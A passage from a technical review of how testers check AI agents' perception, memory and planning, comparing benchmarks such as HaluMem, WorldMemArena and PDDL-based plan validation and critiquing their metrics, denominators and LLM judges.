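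Lim and colleagues also removed objects at random from the simulator's list. Success fell from 74% to 72% with 20% of the objects missing, and to 64% with 40% missing. Success with the vision model was slightly lower, at 62%, which they attribute to its errors falling on objects the task needed, such as a refrigerator. That is plausible, but they used only about 50 tasks, so the difference between 62% and 64% is a single task. The 12-point gap between the full list and the vision model is about six tasks, and it may understate the effect of perception errors, because the simulator still supplied the exact identity of every object whose type the vision model recognised.

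In *OmniSmartHome*, giving the agent true positions helped less than organising the evidence better. A method using only the ordinary, imperfect tools reached 54.1%, three points more than the agent with perfect tools.

Comparable experiments on screen-operating agents improve perception without making it perfect. *MMBench-GUI* (2025) combined different planners with different models for locating elements and found that task success rose roughly in line with location accuracy. Ji and colleagues gave agents a box around the target, predicted by GPT-4o. This raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash got a setting exactly right by 14.9 points.

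More accurate perception doesn't always improve an agent's performance. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had OpenAI's o1 direct a robot arm to open a mechanical puzzle with four interlocking parts. With camera images, o1 misread the result of about 22% of its actions, compared with 5% when it received the true state. Yet it solved the puzzle in eight of ten attempts either way, and reached that rate in 11 steps with images and 15 with the true state.

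Ten attempts per condition are too few to be conclusive, so Zenkri and Brock tested a possible explanation in simulation with GPT-4o. With correct information, the model solved the puzzle in 23% of attempts. When they reversed the reported result of 40% of its actions, it succeeded almost three times as often. The false reports seem to have helped it stop repeating sequences of moves. Both models are old, but the experiment shows that a small gain from perfect perception doesn't prove that an agent perceives well, because a weakness in planning can keep the agent from using what it sees.

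## Checking memory

A memory oracle needs a reference for everything the agent has seen so far in the run, while a perception oracle needs one for only a single view at a time.

### Working out what memory should hold

Testers can compute the reference by going through the log in order. They add each new observation, replace any earlier one that it contradicts, and note which details the agent may drop. Suppose the household robot is again looking for the bedroom mirror. The table shows what its memory should hold at step 12 of one run.

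| Event in the run | Expected memory at step 12 |
|---|---|
| The robot left the kitchen and then crossed the hallway | Both places, in that order |
| It saw the bedroom door closed at step 4 and open at step 9 | The door is open |
| It passed a vase in the hallway | The vase may be present or missing |
| Someone moved a kitchen chair after the robot had left | The chair's old position |

The simulator's full state is a poor reference for memory because it includes facts the robot had no way to learn, such as the chair's new position. A fair reference includes only what came into the robot's view, although the tester can still use the simulator to label those views correctly.

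When the door's state changes, some memory systems overwrite the old fact, while others keep it and mark it as out of date. Either is acceptable if the agent can tell which version is current.

It is harder to judge whether the robot may forget the vase, because that depends on what happens later. In a single navigation task, the tester can require the robot to remember the rooms it visited and the landmarks named in the instruction, and treat everything else as optional. For an assistant that talks to the same person for years, the tester has no such list and has to estimate which facts will matter.

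### Reading the entries or asking questions

Testers can compare an agent's memory with the reference by reading the stored entries or by asking the agent probe questions and checking its answers.

Reading the memory entries shows whether the agent recorded a fact, but not whether it will find and use that fact later. *MemFail* (2026), a collection of memory failures, includes a case where Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The store contained enough information to recover this condition. But when someone asked if she would write from a distant resort, the search returned entries that mentioned only "certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe".

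Probe questions work even when the memory entries are hidden, but the answers can make memory look better or worse than it is. A correct answer may come from the current conversation or from the model's general knowledge (*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, 2026). In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured the effect of general knowledge with questions about public figures and organisations. Without any stored facts, one model answered 8.8% of them correctly and another 24.4%. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) controls for this by asking each question with and without the retrieved entries.

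A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) combines the two methods for systems that place their whole memory in the prompt. The agent made a write error if the right value is missing from the memory text, and a read error if the value is there but the answer is wrong.

The wording of the question matters too. *STALE* (2026) tested 400 situations in which new information implicitly made an old memory invalid, and found that models could recognise the old memory as outdated but still fail to act on the new information. A tester who asks only "Is this still true?" would miss that error. Accuracy can also hide how a system updates its memory. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) notes that two systems may be equally accurate even though one overwrites old facts too readily and the other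 keeps them too long. It proposes controlling the order of the evidence and observing how the answers change, which requires no access to the memory store.

### HaluMem's references

Most memory benchmarks check only a system's answers. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also checks what the system extracts from a conversation and how it updates what it has stored. The benchmark first appeared in November 2025 and tests memory systems such as Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which store facts about a user for a chatbot or agent.

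The researchers created 20 fictional users and gave each one a sequence of events, such as a new job, an illness or a change of taste. They derived the facts to remember, called memory points, from these events and only then generated the conversations, so they didn't have to work out the references from finished conversations. One user, Martin, prefers Labradors until he visits a friend with a golden retriever. His sequence of events includes his preference before and after the visit, so it supplies both versions for the update check.

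Each stage has its own reference:

- For extraction, a list of the memory points that the system should add during a session.
- For updating, pairs of an old fact and the new fact that should replace it.
- For question answering, a correct answer and the memory points that support it.

The system receives the sessions in order, and the tests for a session run as soon as the system has processed it. If the tests ran only at the end, they would not show whether a missing fact was never stored or was stored and later lost. HaluMem-Medium has about 69 sessions per user and a total of 14,948 memory points, 3,122 updates and 3,467 questions. HaluMem-Long adds unrelated material, such as mathematics problems, until each user's history reaches about a million tokens.

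The conversations also contain 2,648 planted false memories. In each, the assistant mentions something untrue about the user, and the user neither confirms nor corrects it. A good memory system should not store the false information.

Eight annotators checked the references for 700 sessions, just over half of HaluMem-Medium, and judged 95.7% of the memory points and question-answer pairs correct. A memory point counted as correct if the conversation supported it. The annotators did not look for facts missing from the list of memory points, so their check is little evidence that the list is complete. A system is not penalized for forgetting an important fact that the list omits.

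### HaluMem's formulas

For extraction, the main measures are:

- Recall = N_correct / N_should, the share of reference memory points that the system extracted.
- Weighted recall = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the importance of memory point i, and sᵢ is 1 if the system extracted it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all.
- Accuracy = Σ sⱼ / N_extract, the average correctness of all N_extract entries that the system stored.
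- Target precision, the same average over only those entries whose topics appear in the reference.
- False memory resistance = N_miss / N_D, the share of the N_D planted false memories that the system did not store.

An LLM judge, GPT-4o, assigns the scores, so they also depend on how reliable that judge is.

Weighted recall is much higher than plain recall for most systems (65.0% compared with 42.9% for Mem0). Chen, Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems prioritise important facts. But weighted recall also gives half credit for partial matches, which would raise the score even if a system ignored importance.

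The difference between accuracy and target precision can be even larger. On HaluMem-Medium, Memobase has a target precision of 92.2% over 5,443 entries, but an accuracy of 32.3% over all 17,081. This implies that the other 11,638 entries average only about 4%. *NLPG* (2026), a later paper on agents that improve themselves, reports the 92.2% as Memobase's "Memory Accuracy", which makes the system look far more reliable than it was.

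HaluMem's F1 score has the same weakness, because it uses recall and target precision. MemOS's F1 rises from 79.7% on HaluMem-Medium to 82.1% on HaluMem-Long, even though its accuracy falls from 59.6% to 43.8%. If the formula used accuracy instead of target precision, F1 would fall from about 66% to 57%.

The recall check is also lenient when the store contains conflicting entries, because the judge is instructed to give the best possible score. A system that stores both "likes parrots" and "dislikes parrots" therefore gets full credit for whichever is right.

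### HaluMem's results

The table shows the main results on HaluMem-Medium. Chen, Niu and colleagues could not score Zep's extraction because its interface did not let them list all the entries from a session.

| System | Recall | Accuracy | False memories rejected | Correct updates | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
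| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3% | 55.5% |

MemOS had the best recall, updating and answers, but it also stored more than half of the planted false memories. Memobase rejected the most false memories, but this is less impressive because it also missed most of the true ones, and a system that stored nothing would reject every false memory. Several people who wrote HaluMem also helped build MemOS, so an independent comparison would be useful.

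On HaluMem-Long, Mem0's recall fell to 3.2% and its share of correct answers to 28.1%. MemOS's recall rose to 81.9%, but it rejected only 28.9% of the false memories. The added material caused Mem0 to store far too little and MemOS to store more of everything, including false memories.

Chen, Niu and colleagues conclude that errors in extraction carry over into updating and answers. The scores fit this, since systems with higher recall generally updated and answered better. But comparing a few systems can't establish that extraction errors are the cause, because the systems differ in many other ways.

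HaluMem also provides little evidence about gradual forgetting, because each question appears only in the session that first makes it answerable. *Route to Remember* (2026) extends the benchmark by repeating the questions 20, 40, 60 and 80 sessions later.

### The denominator problem

HaluMem divides the numbers of correct, wrong and missed updates each by the number of updates that the system should have made. The rate of wrong updates is below 2% for every system in the original study, but a system that rarely updates anything has few chances to make a wrong update.

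Memobase made 5.75% of the required updates, 5.20% correctly and 0.55% wrongly. Counting only the updates it made, its error rate is higher, at about 9.6% (0.55 / 5.75).

| System | Correct, of all required | Wrong, of all required | Wrong, of those made |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 62.11% | 0.42% | 0.7% |
| Zep | 47.28% | 0.42% | 0.9% |
| Mem0 | 25.50% | 0.45% | 1.7% |
| Supermemory | 16.37% | 1.15% | 6.6% |
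| Memobase | 5.20% | 0.55% | 9.6% |

Memobase made about 17 wrong updates out of 180, and MemOS about 13 out of 1,950. Chen, Niu and colleagues warn that the low rates do not show that a system avoids wrong updates, because so few facts reach the update stage. They don't report the second rate, which is also imperfect because the judge counts an update that lacks key details as missed. The number of updates attempted is therefore somewhat higher than the number used here.

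The share of missed updates can include retrieval errors. To check an update, HaluMem retrieves the ten entries most relevant to the new fact and gives them to the judge. If the system stored the new fact but its search ranks it eleventh, the judge records an omission. The search can also hide an update error by failing to return an outdated entry.

This may affect Memobase more than the others. Its interface limits the length of the returned text rather than the number of entries, and the researchers set the limit at 250 tokens. Some of the 94% of updates it missed could therefore be facts it had stored that did not fit.

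Testers with access to the store can look for the new fact there before counting an update as missed. They can also separate updating from extraction by starting every system with the correct old facts. Otherwise, a system that never stored Martin's love of Labradors will fail to replace it, and HaluMem will count the same extraction error twice.

### Newer scores

Later systems have improved on some of these results. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, which checks new facts for conflicts before storing them. On HaluMem-Medium, MOSAIC reached 83.9% recall and 72.0% accuracy, and answered 73.1% of questions correctly. It made 55.8% of the required updates correctly, fewer than MemOS, and 2.85% incorrectly. The incorrect updates were about 4.9% of all the updates it made.

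Zhao and colleagues copied the other systems' scores from the original study but ran MOSAIC with a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-Plus, so some of the improvement may come from the model. *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which trains a model to update its memory more reliably, reports 56.7% recall and 46.8% correct updates on the same data.

*WorldMemArena* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores retrieval as a separate stage, which HaluMem does not. Its 461 tasks include conversations and recorded runs of agents that operate screens or move through buildings. The benchmark lists the facts needed to answer each question, and a judge counts how many the system retrieved. All the systems in the table used the same small model, GPT-5.4-nano.

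| System | Facts written | Update score | Needed facts retrieved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | 85.2% | 58.2% | 85.0% | 57.8% |
| A-Mem | 52.5% | 58.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 86.2% | 59.0% | 73.4% | 51.9% |
| M2A | 86.8% | 56.4% | 64.6% | 50.1% |
| SimpleMem | 78.8% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.9% |

SimpleMem saved many more of the facts to memory than A-Mem but answered fewer questions correctly, and the retrieval scores suggest that this was because it was worse at retrieving them. MemGPT retrieved most of the facts it needed but still got more than 40% of the answers wrong, so its main weakness seems to be in using the facts it retrieves. DeepSeek V4 with the whole history in its prompt answered 69.1% of the questions correctly, more than any of the ten memory systems tested.

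The update scores are less informative because they combine three outcomes. A system gets full credit if only the new fact remains, half credit if both the old and new facts remain, and none if only the old fact remains. A system that stores every new fact and never removes anything would therefore score 50%. All ten systems scored between 53% and 59%, and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which only indexes and searches the history, scored highest. A score of 55% could come from a system that usually keeps both facts, or from one that replaces 55% of the old facts and misses the other updates entirely. Reporting the three outcomes separately would distinguish these systems.

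In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) used HaluMem's conversations to ask 13 systems about the current state of a fact, its earlier state and how it had changed. Early in the history, the search-based system HippoRAG-v2 correctly answered 69.7% of questions about the current state and 33.0% of those about change. Near the end, the figures were 45.4% and 13.4%, and no system in the main comparison reached 20% on questions about change. A tester who asks only for the latest value would miss this weakness.

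Long and colleagues also report that when systems failed, the evidence was retrievable about ten times more often than it was missing, and they conclude that the main problem is using evidence, not finding it. However, they tested whether evidence was retrievable by running a simple search over the original sessions, not over each system's own memory. If a system never stored a fact, the search could still find the session in which the user mentioned it, and the error would count as a failure to use evidence. The result shows that the information was easy to find in the conversations, but not that the systems had it in memory.

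### Stale entries and proper forgetting

A stale entry was once true but no longer is, so finding one requires a record of when each fact changed. Murshed takes these dates from Wikidata, which lists the years a person played for a team or held an office. His benchmark covers 892 such facts, of which he used 468 for the final tests.

In one example, the memory contains two statements about the cyclist Peter Sagan, each naming a different team, and the question is which team he rides for now. Both statements match the question roughly equally well. When a system kept everything and searched by similarity, the top result was out of date for 53.0% of the questions. Ranking the two closest matches by date put the current fact first 92.5% of the time.

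When a memory system ranks a new fact first, the old one usually remains just below it, where it can still mislead the model that writes the answer. Murshed compared a system that had removed old versions of facts with one that had kept them. Both returned the same top entry for all 468 questions, but when the entries showed no dates, their rates of correct answers differed by 29.5 percentage points with one answering model and 65.6 with another. Because a check of only the top entry would miss this difference, Murshed also measures how often the top five entries include both a current and an outdated version of the fact.

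To remove old versions of a fact, a system must recognise that two statements concern the same fact. A method that matched full names put the current fact first for 97.2% of the questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Test data that always repeats the full name will therefore overstate how well a system updates.

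Murshed also found that Graphiti, the software Zep is built on, marked old facts as invalid but ignored those marks in its default search. A tester who read only the store would conclude that the update had worked. This is a good reason to ask a probe question after inspecting the entries.

Agents should also leave some things out of memory. *WorldMemArena* includes jokes and casual remarks that a system should not store. Most of the systems rejected only 23% to 31% of them, while A-Mem rejected 58.9%. Memora, a benchmark described in *Supersede* (2026), penalises answers that rely on superseded or deleted entries. Results from such tests should be read alongside recall scores, since a system can pass them by remembering very little.

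*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) found that none of the agent frameworks it evaluated had a built-in, controlled way to revise stored knowledge.

### CanTest's memory oracle

CanTest compares a description of the robot's memory with labels for what was in view at earlier steps. Its error score at step t is:

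ε = 1 − s(M_t, V_1, …, V_{t−1})

Here M_t is the memory description, V_1 to V_{t−1} are the reference labels for the earlier steps, and s is the similarity score, from 0 to 1, that an LLM judge assigns. The judge accepts synonyms and lowers the score for rooms, objects or events that the labels don't support. Chen and colleagues do not say how low the score must be for memory to count as wrong.

The paper also gives two descriptions of where the reference labels come from. In the method section, they come from the "historical route", which suggests the path the robot followed. In the judge's prompt, they come from the "ground-truth route", which could mean the expert planner's path. The two paths are the same until the robot strays from the expert's route, for example by going from the kitchen through the living room instead of the hallway.

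| Memory record | Labels from the robot's path | Labels from the expert's path |
|---|---|---|
| "Kitchen, then living room" | Accepts | Rejects |
| "Kitchen, then hallway" | Rejects | Accepts |

If the labels came from the expert's path, the oracle would reject a true memory and accept a false one. It could also report a memory error when the decision component had made a wrong turn. The labels more likely come from the robot's own path, because CanTest's image-annotation model labels the robot's current view. The judge receives only the list of labels, so anyone who reuses the method should check which path the list comes from.

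A second weakness is that, even with the right path, the judge may overlook important omissions. The prompt tells it not to penalise summaries that omit minor details, which is sensible because memory need not mention every lamp. But Chen and colleagues list forgetting a visited place or landmark as one of two kinds of memory error. Suppose the robot has walked from the kitchen through the hallway to the bedroom, and its memory contains only "I am in a bedroom with a bed and a mirror". This is true, but the robot has lost its record of where it came from, as in the memory failure they analysed.

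Under the prompt's scoring rules, this record could get 0.8 if the judge treats the missing rooms as minor, or 0.5 if it treats them as important. The judge has little basis for choosing, because the prompt doesn't include the robot's instruction. The judge can also miss errors of order, the other kind being tested, because it checks the order of places only if the memory states one. A record that has lost the order altogether passes that check.

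Chen and colleagues tested their references by substituting them for faulty outputs, which repaired 81% to 84% of the failures attributed to memory. This suggests that the references are good, but the test can't reveal cases of forgetting that the oracle missed.

Scoring omissions and false claims separately, as HaluMem does, would make forgetting easier to detect. The tester could list the rooms visited and the landmarks in the instruction, then count how many the record contains. A second score would measure how much of the record is true. The bedroom record would get full marks for truth but contains only one of the three rooms.

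## Checking plans

Testers can judge a plan by how closely it resembles a reference plan, or by whether it would work under explicit rules. The two methods often disagree. For example, a robot's planned route to a mirror may differ from the reference route and still get there, or nearly match it but include a step the robot can't carry out.

### Comparing two routes

Researchers usually measure how similar two routes are with dynamic time warping (DTW), a method first used for data such as speech and handwriting. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to agents that follow route instructions. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still includes it among its measures.

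DTW treats each route as a list of points. It pairs the points of the reference route R with those of the agent's route Q and adds up the distances between paired points. The two starting points must be paired, as must the two end points. The pairing moves forward along both routes without skipping a point, but it may use a point more than once, so the routes can differ in length. The DTW distance is the smallest total that any such pairing gives.

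The normalised form turns this total into a score between 0 and 1:

nDTW = exp(−DTW / (|R| × d_th))

Here |R| is the number of reference points, and d_th is the arrival threshold, which was 3 m in the simulated buildings that Ilharco and colleagues used. A route identical to the reference scores 1.

Suppose the reference route runs straight for 12 m, with a point every 3 m. One robot takes a detour but reaches the target. Another follows the reference exactly but stops 6 m short. The table shows the best pairing for each.

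| Reference point | Detour | Distance | Route that stops early | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | (0,0) | 0 |
| (3,0) | (3,3) | 3 | (3,0) | 0 |
| (6,0) | (6,3) | 3 | (6,0) | 0 |
| (9,0) | (9,3) | 3 | (6,0) | 3 |
| (12,0) | (12,0) | 0 | (6,0) | 6 |
| Total (DTW) | | 9 | | 9 |

Both routes have an nDTW of exp(−9 / (5 × 3)), or about 0.55, although only one robot reaches the target. Ilharco and colleagues therefore define a success-weighted version, SDTW, which equals nDTW if the agent reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't. The detour has an SDTW of about 0.55, and the other route has an SDTW of 0.

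In a test of nDTW, nine people ranked sets of five routes by which they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to follow the reference route. nDTW matched these rankings better than its closest competitor in 162 sets and worse in 46. This supports using nDTW when the instruction describes a particular route. It is weaker evidence for using nDTW on agents that are free to choose their own way, because the people were asked to assume that the robot should follow the reference.

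The score also depends on how finely the routes are recorded. Adding the points (4.5,3) and (7.5,3) to the detour doesn't change where the robot goes, but it raises DTW to about 15.7, and nDTW falls to 0.35 because the formula divides only by the number of reference points. Testers should use the same spacing for both routes and measure walking distance where they can, since a straight line through a wall can understate how far the robot would have to travel.

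### CanTest's planning oracle

At each step t, CanTest compares the route that the robot plans with the expert's route from that step onward:

ε = 1 − nDTW(planned route, expert's remaining route)

The expert has a full map, so it finds the shortest route or one close to it. If the two example routes were plans, both would get an error score of 0.45, so no cut-off on that score could accept the detour and reject the plan that doesn't reach the target. Also checking that the plan ends within 3 m of the target would distinguish them.

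Chen and colleagues list three types of planning fault: detours, loops and violations of the instruction, such as entering a room that the robot was told to avoid. Detours and loops lower nDTW because their extra or distant points add to the total. Violations are harder to detect with nDTW because an expert that looks only for the shortest route to the target may itself go through the forbidden room. The oracle would then penalise a plan that obeys the instruction.

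A second route of the same length around the other side of a room would also get a poor score. Comparing the routes' lengths instead of their shapes avoids this false alarm.

When Chen and colleagues replaced faulty plans with the expert's route, they repaired 86% to 90% of the failures attributed to planning. This shows that the expert's routes usually work, but the original plans may still have been reasonable, because the expert knew things about the building that the robot may not have known.

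### Validating a plan against rules

Formal validation uses a description of the task instead of a reference plan. The tester writes the description in a language such as PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard notation in automated planning. The description lists the objects, the initial state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. For the household robot, "enter the bedroom" might require the robot to be in the hallway and the bedroom door to be open.

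Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the standard definitions. If γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, then:

- An action a is applicable in s if γ(s, a) is defined, which means that its preconditions hold.
- A plan is executable if each of its actions is applicable in the state that the previous actions produce.
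- A plan is valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal.
- A task is unsolvable if it has no valid plan.

Suppose the bedroom door is closed and the robot plans to cross the hallway, enter the bedroom and stop at the mirror. The route matches the expert's exactly, so its nDTW is 1. A validator rejects the plan because the robot can't enter the bedroom while the door is closed. VAL, a widely used validator, also reports the first step that fails and its unmet preconditions, so a developer can see that the plan lacks a step for opening the door.

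A validator accepts any plan that works, even if it sends the robot through every room first. Testers who care about efficiency have to score it separately, for instance by dividing the length of the shortest valid plan by the length of the agent's plan. The validator can also accept a plan that doesn't work if its rules are incomplete. If they omit that the hallway is too narrow for the robot, for example, the validator will accept a route through the hallway.

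### Testing agents against hidden rules

In a study published in October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave agents tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against a PDDL model that the agents never saw. The 50 tasks, ten of which are unsolvable, include stacking blocks, delivering packages, assigning patients to hospital beds and distributing traffic among servers.

The study covers 1,800 episodes, 1,200 offline and 600 online. In the offline episodes, the model reads the task and returns a complete plan or declares that none exists. In the online episodes, an agent acts one step at a time, using tools that either inspect the current state or change it. Calling an inapplicable action ends the episode, because such an action could be unsafe in a deployed system.

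The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in versions from summer 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. The researchers chose older models without built-in reasoning because they wanted to test prompting methods designed for such models. The results are therefore poor evidence of what current models can do, but they show what validation can reveal.

GPT-4o did best in both regimes. It solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks offline when prompted to reason step by step, and 40% online. These figures are imprecise because there were only 40 solvable tasks, each run once (the 95% intervals are 65–90% and 25–55%). But all four models did worse online, even in a comparison of the simplest method from each regime.

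Inapplicable actions accounted for 89% of the failed offline plans. Checking executability and goal achievement separately also reveals differences between models. When asked directly for a plan, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote executable plans for 45% of the solvable tasks but reached the goal in only 25%. GPT-4o's best method had almost no gap (80% and 77.5%), so its remaining failures were nearly always due to an unmet precondition.

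Online agents rarely checked the state before acting. The inspection rate, the share of actions where the agent had checked the current state since its previous action, was 7.3%. In 58% of the episodes with any action, the agent never checked the state at all. The low rate matters here because so many of the agents' actions were inapplicable, and a check would have exposed the problem. It is not an error in itself, because only the agent changes the state in these tasks, and a perfect planner could keep track without checking.

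The researchers also added a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each action before it took effect. The share of solvable episodes that ended in an inapplicable action fell only from 67% to 66%. The critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state directly.

### Why acting online need be no harder

The online results might seem worse simply because acting step by step is a harder task. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that it need not be. For any offline planner, they construct an online agent that does at least as well:

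1. The agent makes four inspection calls, which together return everything in the offline task description.
2. It runs the offline planner on that information, without taking any action yet.
3. If the planner declares the task unsolvable, the agent submits that answer.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the plan one action at a time and then submits.

Both regimes use the same rules and the same initial state, so a plan that is valid offline is also valid online. A plan with n actions needs n + 5 calls, and every successful offline plan in the study fits within the online limit. The lower scores must therefore come from how the agent presents the task to the model, what it chooses to inspect or when it commits to an action, rather than from the environment. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents probably commit to actions before they have a complete plan, but they did not test this by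 telling agents to plan first.

The proof assumes that the agent can learn the whole initial state before it acts, so it doesn't apply to a robot that has to explore a building to find out where things are.

### Newer models on validated planning

Models have become much better at writing valid plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several generations of models on 360 new tasks and checked every plan with VAL. The tasks are far larger than those in most tests of LLMs, with up to 477 blocks to stack and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. A second version of the tasks replaced all meaningful names with random strings, so that a model couldn't rely on knowing what a truck or a block is.

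| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Best conventional planner (Scorpion Maidu) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best conventional planner, which had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. In its reasoning, it recognised four of the eight types of task despite the random names, so familiarity may explain some of its success. But on the four types it didn't recognise, it also solved only a few fewer tasks with random names than with the original ones.

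Models have little room left to improve on the smaller tasks of PlanBench, an older test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% across four sets of tasks, with or without the help of a formal planning system. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that Gemini 3 also often produces the shortest possible plan in block-stacking tasks.

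These models are newer than those in the October study, and even newer ones have since come out, so low success rates on small, fully described tasks are out of date. However, Corrêa and colleagues gave the models the formal rules, counted only solved tasks and did not have the models act step by step. Their results don't show whether newer models inspect the state before acting or recognise an impossible task.

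### Judging plans without formal rules

Nobody has a complete set of rules for planning a trip or researching a market. For such tasks, *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compares plans with reference solutions and uses an LLM judge. It has 4,209 cases in 22 task categories. In the main setting, the model receives a request and a list of tools and writes a complete plan with the tool calls it would make. The benchmark doesn't execute these calls.

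The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, decides if the plan is correct, grades it from 0 to 1 and marks any of six types of error:

- It misunderstands the goal.
- It leaves out part of the task or concludes too early.
- It violates a constraint in the instructions.
- It has a logic error, such as a step that needs a result no earlier step produces.
- It misuses a tool.
- It contains invented facts or calls a tool that doesn't exist.

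GPT-5 had the highest share of correct plans, at 74.5%. Its most common error was violating a constraint, which it did in 16.4% of its plans. GPT-4o wrote correct plans for 19.5% of the tasks, and more than a third of its plans had logic errors.

Unlike nDTW, the judge is supposed to accept any feasible plan, and its instructions describe the reference as only one valid solution. Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing its verdicts with those of humans. The verdicts differed on four of the 54 correct plans that departed from the reference, and on four of the 213 that followed it. The judge therefore accepts most correct alternatives, though it may be somewhat less reliable on them.

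The judge agreed with the human labels on 92.2% of all 720 labelled plans. The published figures imply that it wrongly rejected 12 of the 413 correct plans and wrongly accepted 44 (about 14%) of the 307 incorrect ones. Without the reference solution, agreement fell to 80.8%, and the judge accepted 96 of the incorrect plans. The reference mainly helps the judge catch errors it would otherwise miss.

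Sun and colleagues also tested whether fixing the errors the judge found would help agents. On 400 tasks from two other benchmarks in which agents do execute their plans, they gave three models the judge's diagnosis and let them revise their plans once. Performance improved for every model on both benchmarks, by 3.4 to 5.5 points on one of them. The judge had access to hidden reference information when it wrote the diagnosis, although it was instructed not to reveal any of the solution. The gains suggest that the errors the judge finds are real, but a developer without references may not get the same improvement.

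| Approach | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to a route (CanTest) | An expert's route | Fair treatment of other good routes, and certainty that the plan arrives |
| Formal validation | Complete rules and a plan that a program can read | Most real tasks, whose rules nobody can fully write down |
| LLM judge with a reference (*Agent Planning Benchmark*) | A reference solution and a capable judge | Proof that the plan works |

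### Recognising unsolvable tasks

If a task has no valid plan, the agent should say that it can't be done. There is no reference plan to compare this answer with, but if the task is small and has formal rules, a program can prove the answer correct by searching every reachable state and finding none that satisfies the goal.

In the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, models recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). More than half of the offline successes came from a single task, in which a robot starts with neither gripper free and so can never pick anything up. Online, about nine in ten of the unrecognised cases ended with an inapplicable action. A log that records only how the run ended would not show that the task was unsolvable and that the agent should not have started it.

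A model might also declare a task unsolvable because it can't find a plan. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) distinguishes self-contradictory problems from those that are solvable but too hard for the model. Testers need to include solvable tasks in the same test, because a model that calls every task unsolvable would be right about every unsolvable one. In the October study, only one of 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks ended with a false claim that no plan exists.

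Sun and colleagues made 400 unsolvable cases by changing solvable ones in four ways. They added a requirement that conflicts with the situation, referred to information the model doesn't have, removed a necessary tool or left out an image. The table shows how often four of the models refused.

| Model | Conflicting requirement | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
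| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |

The results vary so much between the columns that an average would mean little. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, detected most conflicts but usually planned as if it had the missing image.

Both studies tested GPT-4o. It refused about 53% of these cases on average, but recognised unsolvable tasks in only 14 of 90 episodes (16%) with the hidden rules. A likely reason for the difference is that many of Sun and colleagues' cases contain a visible sign of the problem. One request, for instance, requires a verification service and then states that the service is down. In the formal tasks, the model has to work out from the rules that no sequence of actions will succeed.

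Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, provide some evidence that this is a separate ability. They gave open models up to 27 billion parameters in size 1,040 planning questions and tested which statistical model best explained the answers. The best one had two abilities, with the probability of a correct answer given by:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

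Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each ability, and σ converts the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

One ability, which mainly involves judging whether an action is applicable, what it leads to and whether a given plan works, improved with larger models and more reasoning. The ability to judge whether a state can be reached at all hardly improved. Recognising an unsolvable task depends on the second ability, so a high score on solvable tasks is weak evidence that an agent can detect when to stop. It is unknown whether the same split exists in the largest models.

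### Plans made with partial knowledge

A plan can be sensible given what the agent knew and still fail. Suppose the household robot is in the hallway and knows that the mirror is in one of two bedrooms, but has no evidence about which one. One bedroom is 4 m to the west and the other is 10 m to the east. The table shows how far the robot would walk under each plan.

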